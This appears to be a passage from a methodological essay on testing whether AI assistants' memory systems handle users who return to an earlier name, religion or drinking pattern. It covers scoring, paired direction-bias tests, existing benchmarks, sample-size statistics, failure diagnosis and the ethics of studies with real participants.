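P is the share of required current facts that the answer includes, and F is the share of outdated facts that it correctly leaves out. The weight λ is the number of outdated facts divided by the number of all facts checked. Suppose an email to Jo's employer must include three current facts and leave out her former name, "Jonah". If it includes all three but also says "Jonah", P is 1, F is 0 and λ is ¼, so the email scores 0.75, which is high for an email that reveals her former name to her employer.

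Questions about a user's history need their own check because a system can store plenty and still answer wrongly. LongMemEval, a widely used test of long chat histories, includes the question "What was my last name before I changed it?", to which the right answer is Johnson. In a case from *Memory Echo in Single-Agent Long-Term Memory* (2026), a system called A-Mem retrieved five records that all repeated an earlier wrong answer, "20", and gave that answer again.

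Someone also has to mark the replies. Uddin and colleagues used three language models, which decided each point by majority vote and agreed with human annotators 88.3 percent of the time. That may be good enough to rank systems, but it can't establish a failure rate below 1 percent. A text search will find most misused names. People should read every reply that the models flag and a random sample of the rest. They should also read the stored records, because a line such as "probably still a trans man" may never appear in a reply.

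### The direction test

An assistant could use the right name every time and still treat one identity as better. To check for this, the tester swaps A and B in otherwise identical transcripts.

In one transcript, Peter starts as a Catholic, stops believing, and then returns to the Church. In the other, he starts as an unbeliever, joins the Church, and then leaves it. Both end with Peter saying in the same tone that he has gone back, then asking for help with his CV. The tester records whether each reply congratulates him, warns him, or suggests that he talk to a professional or a support group, and then compares the two replies.

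Judges may favour one direction themselves, as participants in the true-self experiments did. The tester can reduce this bias by replacing "Catholic" and "unbeliever" with neutral labels before anyone marks the replies.

Jo's twin transcripts should mention only names and pronouns, because medical details could justify different advice. Nadia's can't be fully symmetrical, because starting to drink heavily and suddenly stopping carry different risks, and a good assistant will give different warnings. Before the test, a clinician should list the warnings that each direction calls for, and the tester should count only warnings that aren't on the list.

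### What existing benchmarks cover

Several recent benchmarks test whether an assistant adapts when a user changes. *MemSyco-Bench* (Xiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) has five kinds of task in which an assistant must decide whether a memory should affect its answer. The kind closest to a user going back is called valid memory selection. In one example, a user who disliked music theory later asks to study chord progressions, and the assistant should follow the newer wish.

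The language model DeepSeek-V4-Flash followed the outdated preference in 16 percent of these cases when it was given the whole conversation, 41 percent when it used the memory system Mem0, and 49 percent with LightMem. Finding the right record often didn't help. With a smaller model, A-Mem retrieved both the old and new preferences in 99 percent of cases, but the model answered only 24 percent of those correctly. Asking DeepSeek "Are you sure?" after it had answered lowered its average accuracy across the five tasks by 10 to 28 points, depending on the memory setup, so asking a model to reconsider is a poor safeguard. The scoring treats the older preference as outdated, so the task can't test whether a system would restore it.

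Memora covers longer periods, simulating ten users for up to three months. It includes 600 questions about their preferences, activities and goals. The memory system A-Mem's score for remembering fell from 72 out of 100 over a week to 41 over a quarter. The average penalty for using outdated memories rose by about 60 percent across the six memory systems. When Uddin and colleagues read 25 failed recommendations, they traced 16 to a preference that the system should have dropped. Users in Memora can reverse a preference, but the published results don't include a separate score for reversals, and the benchmark doesn't cover identity.

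MemConflict follows 12 invented users over four simulated years, with about 124 questions per user. The best system, MemOS, averaged 55 percent across three kinds of conflict. MemConflict is unsuitable for testing how a memory policy handles users who go back, because its simulator limits immediate reversals and because the stable facts it protects from contradiction include "basic personal information", which may cover names.

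The benchmark is more useful for testing partial returns, because it includes preferences that depend on circumstances, such as coffee in the morning and milk in the evening. MemOS matched 84 percent of these preferences to the right circumstances. LangMem, the best system at following updates, matched only 16 percent. A designer who chose LangMem because it handles updates well might find that it mixed up Jo's home and work names.

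*PairPref* (Lu, Wu and Zhang, 2026) is the best template for the direction test. It contains 1,227 pairs of situations in which the user's preference and request stay the same, but the preference should guide the answer in only one. *PairPref* tested eight models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra. They handled both situations correctly in 24 to 66 percent of pairs when choosing from four ready-made replies, but in only 4 to 18 percent when writing their own.

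The two ranges aren't directly comparable because the scoring rules differed, but one example suggests why the format matters. A user who drinks only hand-poured coffee has just enough credit for the self-serve urn. Claude Opus 5 picked the multiple-choice reply that recommended the urn, but when it wrote its own answer, it told the user to skip the urn and try another shop. A test for returning users should score what the assistant writes, since a multiple-choice score could make it look much safer than it is. The preferences in PairPref never change, so it doesn't test returns either.

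Other benchmarks offer useful techniques. *HorizonBench* (2026) includes the user's earlier preference among the possible answers, so testers can tell when a model relies on an old preference and when it makes some other mistake. It also describes ICF-Bench, which tests whether models follow an explicit update that reverses an earlier preference. *DynamicMem* (2026) scores forgetting an unchanged fact separately from missing a change. *Some Memories Must Fade* (2026) compares benchmarks partly by whether later information can replace an earlier value, but its criteria don't include a return to the earlier one. According to *VitaBench* (2026), which is separate from VitaBench 2.0, only 15.6 percent of the 500 questions in one version of LongMemEval concern updates.

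None of these benchmarks reports a separate score for returning to an earlier identity, and neither does STALE or PersistBench. TEPA's return phase comes closest, but it concerns which software tool works. Another benchmark may already fill this gap. The ones discussed here don't measure how often assistants contradict returning users, whether they treat both directions alike, or whether they keep a user's history after a second change.

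### How many transcripts are enough

An assistant that never contradicts a returning user in 300 independent trials could still have a true failure rate above zero. If the rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. This falls to 5 percent when p is 0.99 percent, so the tester can say with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below about 1 percent. The rule of three approximates this limit by dividing 3 by the number of trials. Showing that the rate is below 0.1 percent would take about 3,000 trials without a failure.

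If 100,000 users went back, even a 1 percent failure rate would affect 1,000 of them. The ten transcripts for each combination of history, domain, gap and wording are too few to show that the rate is that low, because even if all ten succeed, the failure rate for that combination could still be as high as 26 percent.

The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent. Asking 12 invented users 25 questions each gives 300 answers, but one bad record could spoil all 25 of a user's answers. A common correction divides the number of trials by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of questions per user and ρ measures how similar one user's answers are. With m = 25 and an assumed ρ of 0.2, the 300 answers count as about 52 independent ones, and the upper limit rises from 1 percent to about 6 percent. Inventing more users is therefore better than asking the same ones more questions.

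The direction test needs a different calculation because its transcripts come in pairs. Here are invented results for 200 of Peter's pairs:

| | Congratulated him on going back to unbelief | Did not |
|---|---|---|
| **Congratulated him on going back to the Church** | 40 pairs | 27 pairs |
| **Did not** | 7 pairs | 126 pairs |

McNemar's test ignores the 166 pairs in which the assistant treated both directions alike. If direction made no difference, the other 34 should split about evenly. The test statistic is:

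(27 − 7)² ÷ (27 + 7) = 11.8

A value above 3.84 would be significant at the usual 5 percent level. A split this uneven would happen by chance less than once in 1,000 times, so the assistant almost certainly favours the return to the Church. An unpaired comparison of 67 congratulations with 47 would give weaker evidence, with a probability of about 3 percent. Zhou and colleagues explain that pairing removes the variation caused by some tasks being easier than others.

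The tester can also work out in advance how many pairs to write. If 70 percent of the differing pairs favour one direction, the test needs about 47 differing pairs for an 80 percent chance of detecting the bias. In the example, 17 percent of pairs differed, so the tester would need about 280 pairs in total. A smaller test that finds no bias may have missed it.

Checking congratulations, warnings and referrals in all three domains takes nine tests. If the tests are independent and there is no bias, the chance that at least one reaches significance at the 0.05 level is 37 percent. Zhou and colleagues used the Holm–Bonferroni correction to account for this. It compares the smallest of the nine p-values with 0.05 ÷ 9, or about 0.006, the next smallest with 0.05 ÷ 8, and so on until one exceeds its threshold.

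### Diagnosing a failure

In another invented example, a tester gives an assistant 200 versions of each history and checks which name it uses for Jo:

| History | Right name on the day of the last change | Right name 30 days later | Contradicted Jo 30 days later |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-B | 98% | 97% | 1% |
| A-B-A | 95% | 41% | 22% |
| A-B-A-B | 97% | 96% | 2% |

This assistant would have scored 91 percent overall at 30 days on a test with 450 A-B histories and 50 A-B-A histories, and the designer might have released it.

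The assistant understood Jo's request to go back to Joanna, because it used the right name that day in 95 percent of cases. Something changed the name back to "Jonah" afterwards. The good score on A-B-A-B is not reassuring, because whatever keeps restoring "Jonah" would also produce the right answer there.

There are two likely causes. The system may have kept Jo's 2024 request never to use "Joanna" and applied it whenever it rewrote her profile, or it may have built the profile from all her chats, in which "Jonah" appears far more often. To find out which, the tester can cut the Jonah period to two short chats. If the score recovers, the number of mentions was the problem. If it doesn't, the tester should remove the old request and rerun the histories.

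The transcripts and stored records can help to explain other failures:

| Sign | Likely cause | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| The old name reappears | The system retrieved an old chat or rebuilt an old summary | Which records the model received with the question |
| The assistant argues ("But you left the Church") | It treats the user's claim as a false premise | Whether the newest statement reached the model, and its instructions for handling conflicts |
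| It praises only one direction | Its training or instructions favour one identity | Whether the bias remains with memory switched off |
| It asks every time ("Are you still Catholic?") | It doesn't save the answer, or treats every hint as a reason to ask | Whether the first answer is in memory |

*Memory Retrieval for Changing Preferences* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a model trained to select messages by how much each one raises the probability of the correct answer, so that searches don't bring back outdated messages. When the stronger of two models read the selected messages, this method averaged 85 percent across four benchmarks, compared with 66 percent for the next best method. It learns from questions with known answers, so a designer would have to include returning users in the training data.

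### What only people who have gone back can show

Testing with simulated users can reveal that an assistant used the wrong name, but it can't show how a reply feels to a real person. A language model playing Nadia might rate "You had 887 sober days, and they still count" as kind. The real Nadia might find it comforting or feel that a machine was managing her. Uddin and colleagues acknowledge that simulated conversations miss some of the ambiguity of real ones. They argue that a system that fails in simulation is unlikely to succeed with real people, but passing the simulation is much weaker evidence.

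A study of how replies feel to users would need people who have relapsed, detransitioned or returned to a religion. Researchers should recruit each group through several channels, because an online detransition group and a survey of transgender people would reach different people. They should also report the groups separately and include some people who have since changed again. Twenty interviews per group could reveal problems designers hadn't thought of, but couldn't show how common they are.

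Participants could compare replies to an invented person before deciding whether to try the assistant with their own history. The researchers should ask them how a reply feels when they first read it and again some weeks later, since a reply that seems warm at first may later seem intrusive. They shouldn't randomly assign anyone a reply they already expect to be harmful, such as one telling Nadia that her counter is back to zero. An ethics committee should review the plan, and participants should know whom to contact if a session upsets them.

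Before agreeing to take part, people need to know what the researchers will store, who will read it and how long they will keep it. Nadia should give her consent while sober. Using real chat logs would require further permission, and the researchers should remove details about friends and relatives who never agreed to take part.

Participants should be able to withdraw without giving a reason or losing payment. When someone withdraws, the researchers should delete that person's transcripts and notes, and any memory the assistant built from them. Before the study begins, the researchers should explain that they can't remove anyone from published results. The deletion controls on commercial assistants leave traces, so the study should run on a separate system that the researchers can wipe themselves.
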